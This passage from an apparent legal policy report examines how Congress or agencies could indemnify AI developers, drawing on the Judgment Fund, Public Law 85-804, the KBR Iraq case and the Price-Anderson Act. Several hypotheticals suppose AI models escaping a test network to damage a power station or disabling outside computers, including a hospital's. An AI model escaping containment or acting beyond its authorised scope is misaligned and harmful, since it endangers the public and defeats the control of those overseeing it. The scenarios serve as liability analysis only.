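Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion first considered whether section 1342 created a debt. The section used "shall" three times, while neighboring sections used "may" where officials had a choice. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress made payments "subject to the availability of appropriations" or set dollar limits, but it did neither in section 1342. The government argued that the Appropriations Clause and the Anti-Deficiency Act made the payments depend on an appropriation anyway. Sotomayor answered that both restrict federal officials but do not stop Congress from creating a debt by statute. She relied on *United States v. Langston* (1886), in which Congress fixed an official's salary at $7,500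 and later appropriated less. The Court held that he was still entitled to the rest.

The riders did not cancel the debt either. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has repealed a law without saying so, especially in a spending bill. These riders blocked money only from "this Act." In earlier cases where Congress canceled payments, it wrote that pay raises "shall not take effect" or blocked money from "this or any other Act." Congress had also considered bills to make the insurance program pay for itself but did not pass them.

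The last question was whether the insurers could sue for the money. The Tucker Act permits a claim based on a statute only if the statute can "fairly be interpreted as mandating compensation." The Court found that section 1342 met this test because its wording was mandatory and it compensated insurers for losses they had already suffered. Justice Alito, dissenting, assumed that the government owed the money but objected that Congress had never expressly given the insurers a right to sue for it. He called the result a "massive bailout" for companies that had taken a calculated risk, and wanted the Court to hear new arguments on whether it should infer such rights.

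Congress could use the same approach for AI. If a law provided that the government "shall pay" a developer's court-ordered liabilities above $10 billion, the developer would not need an official to sign an indemnity, so the Anti-Deficiency Act's limits on officials would not matter. The developer could sue even if Congress never appropriated the money. But a law under which an agency "may" indemnify developers would probably not give them a right to payment until the agency signed an agreement, because the Federal Circuit presumes that "may" leaves officials a choice.

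The decision is less helpful to a developer that has only assurances from officials. The insurers had received several, but they won because of the statute, and the Court did not decide whether the assurances had created a contract.

A later Congress could still end an AI indemnity program if it used clear enough language. It could suspend the payments, or appropriate a smaller sum and declare it full compensation. Acting before a disaster would be legally safer, because the Court warned that reading the riders as a repeal would raise serious questions about whether they took away rights the insurers already had.

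### The Judgment Fund

The insurers could collect from the Judgment Fund even though Congress had refused to fund their program. Before 1956, Congress had to appropriate money separately for most judgments against the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* cites a 1933 study that found Congress had declined to pay only 15 judgments in the previous seventy years. Reviewing the judgments took legislators' time and delayed payment, while interest could accumulate. Congress created the fund in 1956 for judgments of up to $100,000. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Judgments, awards, and compromise settlements*, appropriates whatever amounts are necessary.

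According to GAO, the Judgment Fund can pay an award only if the award is final, it rests on one of the laws that the statute names, and Congress has not provided for payment elsewhere. Applying the third condition, GAO decided that awards returning money from the Justice Department's Asset Forfeiture Fund had to be paid from that fund. The U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise states that the Judgment Fund cannot pay if another source is legally available.

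This condition could limit what an AI developer is paid if Congress creates a special indemnity fund. If the fund held $1 billion and a disaster cost $5 billion, the government might argue that the Judgment Fund could not cover the rest because Congress had already provided for payment elsewhere. A well-drafted law would state whether the developer has any right to payment after the special fund runs out.

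The Judgment Fund also pays only judgments against the United States, while the victims of an AI disaster would mostly sue the developer. Zech made this point about nuclear accidents, where victims' judgments would be against the companies. The fund would pay only if the government failed to honor its indemnity and then lost a second lawsuit over it. The two lawsuits could take a long time. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a court took five years to decide some economic claims, and some injury claims were still pending in 1986.

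If the indemnity is part of a procurement contract, the agency may still bear the cost even when the Judgment Fund pays. The Contract Disputes Act, which governs most disputes over federal purchases, requires the agency to reimburse the fund from money the agency has available or ask Congress for more.

None of this helps a developer whose indemnity was void from the start, just as the District of Columbia's appropriation for judgments did not help the insurer in the Union Station case. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the Judgment Fund lets courts award money whenever they think a claimant deserves it.

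Settlements may be a loophole. The Justice Department can use the Judgment Fund to settle a pending or imminent lawsuit, but only if the fund could have paid a judgment in that suit. An unauthorized indemnity should fail this test, since a court would not enforce it. But a settlement can end a case before a judge rules on the indemnity, which leaves the Justice Department to decide whether its own settlement qualifies. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes recent settlements on the ground that Congress did not intend the fund as an alternative way to finance "major executive branch policy decisions."

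An administration that wanted to rescue an AI developer might therefore try to settle a suit over a void indemnity, and it is unclear who could challenge the payment in court. The developer could not count on such a settlement, because it would depend on who was in office when the claims arrived.

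## Indemnities for defense contractors under Public Law 85-804

An AI developer that works for the military may be able to get an unlimited indemnity without a new act of Congress. Congress passed Public Law 85-804, codified beginning at 50 U.S.C. § 1431, in August 1958. It lets the President authorize agencies with national defense functions to make and amend contracts "without regard to other provisions of law" about contracts, whenever he thinks this would help the national defense. The statute does not mention indemnities, but agencies have long relied on it to indemnify companies that run ammunition plants or build nuclear-powered ships.

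The law applies only during a national emergency and for six months afterward. According to the Brennan Center's *Presidential Power*, it began as a temporary wartime shortcut but has stayed in effect since 1958. When the underlying state of emergency ended in 1978, Congress let the law continue.

Presidents have read "national defense" broadly. In 2014 Barack Obama let the US Agency for International Development indemnify contractors whose work in Africa exposed them to Ebola. In April 2020 Donald Trump extended the law to the Department of Veterans Affairs for contracts to fight COVID-19. The agencies with standing authority under the law include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the Pentagon, so an AI developer would not necessarily need a weapons contract to qualify.

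### How a 1971 order lifted the limit on amounts

Dwight Eisenhower put the law into effect in November 1958 with Executive Order 10789. The order let agencies set aside many contract rules, but they still could not promise more money than they had. Paragraph 1 let the Defense Department use the law only "within the limits of the amounts appropriated" and of any contract authority Congress had provided. Franklin Roosevelt's Executive Order 9001 had contained the same limit, which is why DuPont's argument based on the First War Powers Act failed at trial.

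In July 1971, President Richard Nixon amended this limit by adding paragraph 1A, which lets an agency indemnify a contractor beyond the agency's appropriations for claims arising from risks that the contract "defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature." An official at or above the level of a military service's Secretary must approve the indemnity in advance. The amendment came too late for the Agent Orange manufacturers in *Hercules*.

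An executive order alone cannot override the Anti-Deficiency Act, because the Act's exception requires a law. Paragraph 1A is therefore valid only if Congress gave the President this power in the 1958 statute, which does not name the Act. A skeptic could argue that the Anti-Deficiency Act regulates what officials spend rather than how they make contracts, and that the Congressional Research Service expects contract authority to be express. Eisenhower's limit might also suggest that nobody in 1958 thought the statute gave him that power.

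The arguments for paragraph 1A are stronger. The Anti-Deficiency Act is partly a law about making contracts, because it restricts when officers may sign them. Section 1431's general grant of power contains no limit to appropriated amounts. Eisenhower's order added that limit, so Nixon only had to withdraw it. In *Shell Oil*, the Federal Circuit read a similar grant in the First War Powers Act as letting the President set aside the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Supreme Court in *Hercules* listed Public Law 85-804 among the statutes that allow indemnities.

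GAO also accepts the exception. Its *Environmental Cleanup* (1994) describes the law, together with the order and procurement rules that implement it, as authority to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. GAO worried about the possible cost and the quality of the Pentagon's reports to Congress but did not question the power itself. A developer with an indemnity under paragraph 1A could be fairly confident that a court would not void it for lack of an appropriation.

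### From request to signed clause

The contractor first sends a request to the contracting officer. Under Part 50 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the request must define the risks and explain how the contractor would be exposed to them. The contractor must also list its insurance policies, with the limits, deductibles and exclusions of each, and state whether more insurance is available and what it would cost.

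The contracting officer reviews the request with lawyers and program staff and can refuse it. To recommend it, the officer sends the agency head a definition of the risk that both sides have agreed on and states that the indemnity would help the national defense. The officer must also state that the contractor's liability could exceed the financial protection it can reasonably get, and that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements. Explosives makers have detailed safety rules to follow, but for an AI model, the agency might first have to decide which requirements apply.

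Only the agency head can approve the indemnity, however small. In the military services, this means the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force. The agency head signs a memorandum of decision, and the contracting officer then puts the definition of the covered risks and the indemnity clause into the contract. The contract must also cite the statute and the order and repeat the national defense finding. Without this paperwork, the contractor could face the kind of dispute over delegated authority that the oil companies had in *Shell Oil*.

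Neither the statute nor the order defines "unusually hazardous." The agency and the contractor define it in each contract, and the order makes the agency head's approval "final." So an agency could probably apply the term to an AI system, even though Nixon's amendment long predates the technology.

An agency may use Public Law 85-804 only if it has no other adequate legal authority. Further restrictions apply to any technology that the Secretary of Homeland Security could designate as anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits sellers' liability. The Secretary of Defense can indemnify the maker of such technology only after finding it necessary for timely and effective military or intelligence work. Other agencies need advice from Homeland Security and approval from the White House budget office. These rules could affect an AI developer because the SAFETY Act's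 definition of technology includes software and threat assessments.

### The $150 million notice

Section 1431 also requires an agency to notify the armed services committees before using the law to obligate the United States for more than $150 million. The agency must then wait for 60 days of continuous session. Breaks of more than three days by either house don't count toward the 60, so the wait can last much longer than two months. In 2022, Congress raised the threshold to $150 million from $25 million.

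The procurement rules exempt indemnities from this requirement, but the statute does not. Presumably the drafters of the rules thought that an indemnity does not obligate any particular amount until a loss occurs. That view has been harder to defend since GAO concluded in a 2018 opinion that a capped promise counts in full at signing. A court that followed GAO's reasoning might conclude that an agency had to notify Congress before it signed an unlimited indemnity. Paragraph 1A would not remove that duty, because a President can withdraw a limit set by executive order but not one set by statute. A developer that wants billions of dollars in protection should therefore ask the agency to send the notice and wait before signing, even though the regulation does not require it.

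The overhaul of the procurement rules has changed this process only slightly. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*, as codified in March 2026, includes a warning against using the law in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity" in defense work. The overhaul text, which the law firm Schwabe had compared with the old version by August 2025 in *FAR Part 50* (2025), drops this warning and the requirement that the agency head's memorandum state the estimated potential cost. Both versions require the agency head's approval and keep the exemption from the limit on appropriated amounts.

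### What the clause covers

The standard clause is 52.250-1, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). The government agrees to cover third-party claims, including those by the contractor's own employees, for death, personal injury, and loss of, damage to, or loss of use of property. It also covers the reasonable cost of fighting or settling a lawsuit, and damage to the contractor's or the government's property, but not lost profits. Coverage is limited to losses from risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear.

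Some of the harm from an AI catastrophe might fall outside these categories. If a model shut down a payment network for a week, businesses could lose billions of dollars in sales without any injury or physical damage. They might argue that they had lost the use of their property, but the result would be uncertain. The agency could not fix this just by defining the risk more broadly, because paragraph 1A lists the types of claims that may exceed appropriations. An indemnity for any other type would still be subject to Eisenhower's limit.

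The government pays only what insurance does not, and the contractor pays its own deductible. Suppose a contractor owes victims $5 billion and has a policy that pays up to $1 billion above a $50 million deductible. The government would pay $3.95 billion. If the contractor had cut the policy to $400 million after the agency head approved the indemnity, the government would still owe only $3.95 billion, and the contractor would have to pay the missing $600 million itself. The agency head can also require a contractor to carry a set amount of insurance.

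The exclusion for misconduct is narrow. If a contractor's directors or senior managers cause a loss through willful misconduct or bad faith, the government does not have to pay for the contractor's own property or for the government's claims against the contractor, but it still covers claims by injured members of the public. Paragraph 1A also expressly allows indemnities for the contractor's negligence, which OLC had ruled out for agencies that lacked a special statute. An AI developer could therefore be covered for victims' claims even if its executives had knowingly ignored a danger.

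Under the indemnity clause, the government pays only if the agency head determines that the amount is "just and reasonable," and the clause gives no standard for deciding this. A hostile administration could use this condition to delay or reduce a payment, though the contractor could challenge the decision. The contractor must also notify the government promptly of any claim and follow its directions if the government takes over the defense.

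### KBR and the Iraqi water plant

Kellogg Brown & Root Services (KBR) asked for an indemnity on March 3, 2003, while preparing to repair Iraq's oil infrastructure for the Army. The contracting officer called the work "an unprecedented contract for an unprecedented situation." The Army awarded the contract on March 8, with a guaranteed minimum of $500,000 and an estimated maximum of $7 billion. The Secretary of the Army approved the indemnity on March 19, and the clause took effect the next day, seventeen days after KBR's request.

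The contract's definition of unusually hazardous risks included explosions, exposure to chemical and biological agents, and the "sudden or nonsudden release" of toxic substances. One of the sites was a water treatment plant near Basra, where sodium dichromate, a cancer-causing chemical that prevents corrosion, had contaminated the soil. American and British soldiers who had guarded KBR's workers or the plant later sued the company for exposing them to the chemical. In 2012 an Oregon jury awarded one group $85.2 million, which the judge reduced to $81 million.

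KBR had asked the government to take part in the lawsuits, but the Army said its policy was to remain neutral. The Army had reimbursed KBR for defending an earlier arbitration brought by the company's former workers, but in 2011 it twice refused to indemnify KBR against the soldiers' claims. KBR sued in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims over the same clause. After the court dismissed that suit, KBR promised to refile its claims, The Washington Times (2014) reported.

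KBR then won before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between contractors and the military. In *Appeals of Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc.* (2015), Administrative Judge Delman held that the soldiers' repeated exposure to the powder fit the words "nonsudden release." The Army argued that it had never meant to pay for KBR's own misconduct, and cited the Oregon trial judge's finding that KBR concealed the danger. Delman answered that misconduct would not matter even if proven, because the clause excludes it only for government claims and the contractor's own property.

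The Board decided that KBR was entitled to indemnification, but not how much the Army owed. KBR was claiming more than $30 million in legal costs. It had no damages to pass on because an appeals court had thrown out the Oregon judgment, finding that the court there lacked jurisdiction over the company. KBR later won the soldiers' Texas case too, according to Susman Godfrey's *KBR Wins in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit*.

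The Board ruled more than twelve years after the Army signed the clause. A large contractor could carry $30 million in legal bills for that long, but an AI developer that owed billions to victims might go bankrupt before it won. Paragraph 1A partly solves this by letting the government pay victims directly, but the developer cannot force it to do so early.

The developer should also note the word "nonsudden." Without it, the Army could have argued that a chemical lying in the soil for months was not the kind of accident the contract covered. An AI contract would raise similar questions about harm that builds up slowly, such as small errors that a model introduces into medical software over several years.

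### Where the money comes from

Public Law 85-804 lets an agency promise to indemnify a contractor but does not appropriate money to pay the indemnity. The agency has to use its existing appropriations or ask Congress for more, and if it does neither, the contractor can sue and try to collect from the Judgment Fund.

The payments that GAO found in 1994 were small enough for the military to absorb. In 1988 the Army paid the National Defense Corporation $5 million from a procurement account for environmental cleanup in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, because it wanted the company to keep producing essential parts. An Army official later told GAO that this might not have been an action under Public Law 85-804. The Navy said its contracts obliged it to cover three shipbuilders' share of the cost of cleaning up low-level radioactive waste at Maxey Flats, Kentucky. It estimated that share at $2 million.

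A separate statute, *Research and development contracts* (10 U.S.C. § 3861, formerly § 2354), lets the Army, Navy and Air Force indemnify research contractors against unusually hazardous risks. It is more specific about money than Public Law 85-804. Under the Defense Department's rule, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, contracting officers must clearly define the specific risks and submit the definition for approval with the request.

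| | Public Law 85-804 | 10 U.S.C. § 3861 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts that would help the national defense | Research or development contracts of a military department |
| Who approves | Agency head | Secretary of the military department |
| Required link to the contract | Loss arises from a risk the contract defines | Loss also arises from "direct performance" of the contract |
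| Misconduct by senior managers | Excludes government claims and the contractor's property | No exclusion in the statute |
| Source of payment | None named | Money obligated for the contract, unobligated research funds, or a special appropriation |

The research statute has a clear advantage for a developer because it expressly authorizes indemnities, so nobody has to infer the power from a general phrase about contract law. But it does not expressly let the department promise more money than it has. It provides that payments "may be made from" the three sources in the table. A court could read this list as only identifying the accounts officials can use, in which case the government would still owe the full amount if those accounts ran out. Or a court could read it as limiting the contractor to whatever the accounts contain.

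The first reading seems better, because Congress set no cap and did not make the indemnity subject to available funds. Under *Maine Community*, courts give weight to such omissions. But that case concerned a statute that required the government to pay, while section 3861 only lets the department agree to an indemnity. A developer with a $5 billion exposure would be safer under paragraph 1A, where the indemnity is expressly not limited to appropriated amounts. The agency would first have to explain why section 3861 was inadequate, and this uncertainty about payment would be a good reason.

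The research statute would also stop protecting the developer once the research ended. If an Air Force model escaped its test network during development and damaged a power station, the loss would plausibly arise from direct performance of the contract. The developer would have a much harder time arguing that if the same thing happened three years after the Air Force put the finished model into service.

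### How often agencies use the law

The Defense Department reported 2,874 actions under Public Law 85-804 between 1962 and 1993, according to GAO. The Navy accounted for 2,035 of these, the Air Force for 567 and the Army for 255. These figures overstate the number of indemnities because they include other uses of the law, such as changing a contract's price. But one action could cover several contracts, as with a 1990 Army entry that covered 18 ammunition plants.

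The reports gave Congress little idea of the possible cost. The Army put the indemnity clause into contracts at 20 ammunition plants in the early 1990s and defined the risk to include releases of hazardous substances. The Defense Department expected to spend about $800 million cleaning up those plants. Yet the Army reported the potential cost of the indemnities at 18 of them as zero because it could not work out the figure. GAO could not find where the Army had reported the clauses at the other two.

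The department's report for 1995 followed the same practice. It appears in the Congressional Record's *Contractual Actions, Calendar Year 1994 to Facilitate National Defense* (1996), whose heading gives the wrong year. The department approved 35 contingent liabilities, 33 for the Navy and two for the Air Force. It listed their cost as zero and explained in a footnote that the real amount was unpredictable and "could entail millions of dollars." Inside Defense reported that the department later released documents, after questions from an Oregon congressman, showing indemnity clauses in more than 120 of its contracts.

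An agency could give an AI company an indemnity without the public finding out. Executive Order 10789 lets the military keep its records secret if disclosure would harm national security, and the Air Force classified one of its two indemnities in 1995. Congress repealed the law's own reporting requirement in 1998, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts*. The order still requires the Defense Department to report to Congress each March, but the department can leave out sensitive details. The lack of a published indemnity would therefore be weak evidence that no AI company has one.

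### Military models and consumer products

Suppose the Navy hires a developer to build a model that defends its computer networks with little human supervision. The Navy could easily make the national defense finding, and the developer could probably show that insurers would not cover the worst outcomes at a reasonable price. The contract might define the unusually hazardous risk as the model entering or disabling computers outside the Navy's networks. If the model then shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, the families' claims would fall within both that definition and the indemnity clause.

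The same definition would not clearly cover an attack on the hospital by someone who had stolen the model. The model would still have disabled outside computers, but the Navy could argue that it had accepted only the risk of the model malfunctioning, not of someone else misusing it. The developer should ask for separate wording on theft and misuse, and on harm from later versions of the model.

If the developer also sells a similar model to the public and a customer uses it to attack the hospital, the Navy contract would probably not cover the loss. Because Clause 52.250-1 lacks the words "direct performance," a developer might argue that it covers any loss from a defined risk, no matter who was using the model. But the contracting officer's file must state that the contract itself will involve the hazardous risks, and a customer's use of a consumer product has nothing to do with the Navy's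 contract.

The Navy could try to solve this by defining the risk to include the developer's commercial products. It might reason that the military depends on the company, and that a ruinous lawsuit over a chatbot would leave the Navy without its supplier. The executive order supports a broad view, since it covers property and services that are merely "convenient for the national defense," and judges would be reluctant to second-guess a Secretary on that question. Still, the Navy would be insuring a company's whole business under a power to make defense contracts. A court could more easily accept an indemnity for a model that the military and the public both use than one for products the military has never bought.

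If both groups use the same model, the contract also needs a rule for losses that come from a shared defect. A thief might copy the model from the company's commercial servers while an identical copy is running on a Navy network. The developer would say that the Navy had indemnified the stolen model, and the Navy would say that the theft had nothing to do with its contract. The dispute would have no clear answer unless the definition specified which copies it covered.

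After a disaster, a developer without the clause could ask for help under another part of Public Law 85-804. An agency may raise a contract's price, with nothing in return, if a loss would cripple a company whose work is essential to the national defense. But this relief is still limited to appropriated amounts and subject to the $150 million notice. The loss must also arise under a defense contract, which would exclude most losses from consumer products.

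Agencies can refuse such requests even when their own officials encouraged the spending. Martin Marietta and two subcontractors put their own money into an Army air defense system in the late 1980s, after Martin Marietta repeatedly asked the Army to protect its investment. The Army eventually agreed to make its "best effort" to process the request. The Secretary of Defense canceled the program in January 1992, and the Army's contract adjustment board told the company that indemnification was no longer suitable relief. The three companies then asked for $110.7 million to cover their losses, and the Army refused.

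## The nuclear indemnity in the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets federal agencies promise billions of dollars for nuclear accidents before Congress has appropriated the money. It specifies whom the government will indemnify, caps the amount, and lists the parts of the Anti-Deficiency Act that do not apply. Congress has amended the Act many times, and its main provisions are now in section 2210 of title 42, which OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* reproduces with its history.

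### Atomic contracts before 1957

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Engineering District, the Army organization that built the first atomic bombs, hired private companies to build and run its plants. The companies could not buy ordinary insurance against the hazards of nuclear materials, so they often asked the government for an indemnity. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of Energy Department contractors, describes indemnities that covered almost any loss connected with a company's contract, generally as long as the loss came from the radioactive, toxic or explosive properties of the materials. But most were subject to the availability of funds. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, took over the program and continued the practice.

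In 1954 Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies, which worried about who would pay for an accident. At hearings in 1956, Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, described the indemnities for his company's naval nuclear work. They would pay only if funds were available, did not cover liabilities that arose after the work ended, and did not protect Westinghouse's suppliers, which had to negotiate their own. Companies working on the same project could therefore have very different protection.

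The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left contractors out of the bill it drafted because it had assumed that its existing power to indemnify them was enough. Senator Clinton Anderson added them in May 1956 so that the AEC could treat contractors and private reactor operators more consistently. The older indemnity clauses were limited to available funds, so they would have been least useful after a very large accident.

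### What the government promises its contractors

The Energy Department, which now has the AEC's role of hiring nuclear contractors, gives the largest of these indemnities. Under section 2210(d), the Secretary of Energy "shall" indemnify anyone whose contract with the department involves a risk of public liability, unless the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, already cover the work. Public liability means legal liability for injury, death or property damage from the hazardous properties of nuclear material, with a few exceptions such as certain workers' compensation claims.

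The indemnity was optional until Congress made it mandatory in 1988, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023). Unlike under Public Law 85-804, a contractor therefore does not have to persuade an agency head that its work deserves protection. For accidents in the United States, the indemnity also covers anyone else who may be liable, so a supplier or trucking company would have the same protection as the company that signed the agreement.

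The statute caps the indemnity at $10 billion per accident and requires the Secretary of Energy to adjust the cap for inflation at least every five years. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) gives the current maximum as $16.6 billion. This total covers everyone liable for the accident, including any legal costs the Secretary approves. For accidents abroad, the limit is $2 billion.

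Congress set the indemnity at $500 million in 1957 and left it there for three decades despite inflation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) recommended giving contractors the same limit as commercial reactors, and in 1988 Congress raised both to about $7 billion. When Congress raised the indemnity to $10 billion in 2005, it also amended all existing agreements so that contractors did not have to renegotiate them.

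The department may require a contractor to carry insurance that pays first. In *Price-Anderson Act Nuclear Accident Liability Protection*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Fultz (1987) said the department had not done so because it generally reimbursed contractors for all their costs. The government would in effect have paid the premiums.

The Act also limits what victims can recover from the companies. Section 2210(e) caps the combined liability of everyone covered at the amount of the indemnity plus any insurance the department requires. If an accident at an uninsured contractor's plant caused $20 billion in damage, the department would owe $16.6 billion and the contractor would owe nothing for the other $3.4 billion. An AI developer with a capped indemnity but no matching limit on its liability would itself have to pay any damages above the cap.

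In return, contractors give up some control over claims. Once the department decides it will probably have to pay, it may take over a contractor's defense, and it has final authority over settlements. For an accident that the government classes as extraordinary, a contractor may have to waive certain defenses under the agreement, such as the victim's own carelessness.

The Act does not exclude losses from gross negligence or willful misconduct. In 2005 Congress rejected a House proposal to let the Attorney General recover the government's payments from companies whose intentional misconduct caused the loss. Contractors that break nuclear safety rules instead face civil penalties, which Congress introduced in 1988.

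### How subsection (j) sets aside the Anti-Deficiency Act

Section 2210(j) lets the NRC or the Energy Department, when administering section 2210, "make contracts in advance of appropriations" and incur obligations without regard to certain provisions of title 31. The power to make contracts in advance is contract authority, one of the funding methods in GAO's 1986 letter.

| Provision | What it normally does |
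|---|---|
| Section 1341 | Bars commitments that exceed an appropriation or come before one |
| Section 1342 | Restricts the use of voluntary services |
| Sections 1349 and 1350 | Provide for discipline and criminal penalties |
| Section 1351 | Requires agencies to report violations |
| Chapter 15, subchapter II | Makes agencies divide up their appropriations, usually over the year, and stay within each share |

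The permission to contract early would by itself satisfy the rule against committing money before Congress provides it. The list of provisions also lets an agency exceed an appropriation it already has and protects the officer who signs from discipline or prosecution. Until 1988, the subsection cited section 3679 of the Revised Statutes, the Anti-Deficiency Act's former location, instead of this list.

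Subsection (j) does not mention the Adequacy of Appropriations Act, but it does not need to, because that statute allows any contract that a law authorizes.

The subsection also omits section 1501, the recording statute, which is in a different part of chapter 15. Under the reasoning of GAO's 2018 opinion on office leases, the department might therefore have to record the full $16.6 billion whenever it signed an agreement. This could make its accounts look alarming but should not affect the contractor's rights, because subsection (j) sets aside section 1341.

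The waiver covers only what the rest of section 2210 allows. If the Secretary promised a contractor $30 billion, or agreed to cover a chemical spill that involved no nuclear material, the department would need other authority for the extra protection.

Subsection (j) also appropriates no money. The Nuclear Waste Fund, which pays for certain waste disposal work, would cover accidents arising from that work up to a limit. Section 2210 provides no source of payment for other contractors' claims, so the money would have to come from the same sources as under Public Law 85-804.

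The agencies can charge for indemnities, but the fees are small and the Act does not put them into a fund for claims. The basic rate for a commercial facility is $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat it can produce. A reactor that can produce 3 million kilowatts of heat would owe $90,000 a year before any discount.

Claims to date have been far below the limit. Brown reports that payments had totaled about $1.5 million by the 1988 renewal, including $266,000 in settlements after a 1961 reactor accident in Idaho. Later settlements were larger, at about $78 million for the Fernald litigation in Ohio and $325 million for the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. The Rocky Flats settlement was about 2 percent of today's maximum. No one knows how quickly Congress would provide the money for a claim of $10 billion or more.

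### How commercial reactors cover one another

The government no longer indemnifies the operators of large commercial reactors, who mostly pay for accidents themselves under a system Congress introduced in 1975. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get on reasonable terms. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy pays, all the operators owe a retrospective premium, which is charged only after the accident.

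NRC's *Nuclear Insurance Under The Price-Anderson Act* puts the maximum premium at $158 million per reactor. If the total is not enough to cover claims, each operator can owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The United States has more than 90 operating reactors, so the premiums alone could raise over $14 billion.

Congress phased out the government's share by formula. Section 2210(c) offers an indemnity of up to $500 million to licensees that must carry less than $560 million of financial protection, which includes private insurance and retrospective premiums. The indemnity falls by one dollar for every dollar of required protection above $60 million. A licensee required to carry $160 million would get up to $400 million of indemnity, and one required to carry $560 million would get none. Large reactors must now carry far more than $560 million.

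The government may still have to lend the industry money, because the Act limits how much of the premium an operator can owe in one year. Before adjustment for inflation, the statute caps the premium at $95.8 million and annual payments at $15 million, so full payment would take more than six years. If victims' valid claims fell due sooner, the NRC would have to ask Congress for an appropriation or, if an appropriations act allowed it, borrow from the Treasury. The operators would then repay the money with interest, but victims might have to wait for Congress to act.

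| Company or institution | Who pays | Limit per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial reactor | Private insurers, then all large reactor operators | The reactor's policy, plus $158 million per reactor and the surcharge |
| Smaller licensee that must carry insurance | Private insurers, then the NRC | Up to $500 million from the NRC |
| Nonprofit educational institution with a research reactor | The NRC, above the first $250,000 | $500 million from the NRC |
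| Energy Department contractor, accident in the United States | The Energy Department | $16.6 billion |
| Energy Department contractor, accident abroad | The Energy Department | $2 billion |

### Losses above the limit

If the damage exceeds the limit, section 2210(e) provides that Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it determines is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for where to find the money, and at least one compensation plan. Senate rules let members move a plan out of committee after 20 days and limit debate on it to ten hours. But the Senate can change these rules at any time, and it does not have to approve any plan.

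Victims could not sue the government for losses above the indemnity limit. Under section 2210(d), the Secretary "shall indemnify" contractors up to a stated amount, but the promise about larger losses leaves Congress to decide what action is necessary. The NRC describes that promise as a commitment to determine whether more disaster relief is required. The United States also belongs to an international nuclear liability treaty that would provide extra money, which NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* (2025) puts at only about $57 million.

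H.R. 1414, a 1987 House bill to renew the Act, contained a much stronger promise for nuclear waste accidents. If Congress had not provided full and prompt compensation within a year of receiving the President's plan, the limit on liability would have disappeared, and the government would have had to pay the excess from the Nuclear Waste Fund or general revenues. The current Act has no such deadline. Fultz noted that, under the bill, Congress could still have avoided a dispute by passing a law declaring that whatever it had provided was full and prompt.

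Once a federal court found that claims might exceed the $16.6 billion liability limit, payments could not go above 15 percent of that amount, or about $2.5 billion, without the court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest would have to set aside money for injuries that might not appear until later.

### Lapses and renewals

Congress has always given the indemnity authority an expiry date. When it expires, agencies can't sign new indemnities under the Act, but existing ones continue. A commercial reactor operator keeps its coverage for the life of the license if it received its construction permit before the authority expired. Energy Department contracts typically last only five years, so a lapse affects contractors much sooner.

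The department's authority lapsed from August 1, 1987, to August 20, 1988. Its contracts with the University of California to run the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories were due to end on September 30, 1987. Brown writes that the two sides had to choose between signing new contracts without Price-Anderson coverage and closing the laboratories. They signed on September 18, with indemnities under Public Law 85-804 instead. The companies running the Nevada Test Site and Brookhaven National Laboratory also renewed without Price-Anderson coverage.

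General Electric refused to do the same for a new nuclear power project. Contractors had told Congress that they would not work without the Act's protection, and some congressional staff pointed to the University of California as evidence that at least one would. The lapse suggests that contractors already running a laboratory may accept a weaker indemnity for a while, but a company considering new work can more easily refuse.

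When Congress renewed the Act in 1988, it made the Price-Anderson indemnity the only one for public liability under contracts signed during the lapse, even if they contained a Public Law 85-804 clause.

The authority lapsed again in the early 2000s. The Energy Department could not sign new indemnities from August 1 to December 2, 2002. Congress then briefly extended its authority twice, the second time until the end of 2006. The NRC's authority to cover new reactors lapsed from August 1, 2002, to February 20, 2003, and again from December 31, 2003, until August 8, 2005, when President George W. Bush signed a renewal for both agencies through 2025.

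The Act now expires on December 31, 2065. Congress extended the Act in 2024 through section 107 of Public Law 118-47, a spending package that replaced 2025 with 2065 throughout section 2210. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizing Price-Anderson Act Is Vote of Confidence for Nuclear* (2024) gives the expiry date as 2061, but 2061 is the deadline for the agencies to tell Congress whether the Act is still needed. The Senate had also considered a twenty-year extension, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, but the package used the House's forty years.

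### Cotter's claim against the government

Even when an indemnity is plainly lawful, the government may dispute whom it covers. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works began refining uranium in St. Louis for the atomic weapons program in 1942. Twenty years later, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave it a Price-Anderson indemnity that also covered "other persons indemnified." In 1966 the AEC sold about 117,000 tons of radioactive leftovers, "as is," to a mining company. A lender soon foreclosed on the company and in June 1967 sold part of the material to Cotter Corporation, which wanted to extract the uranium.

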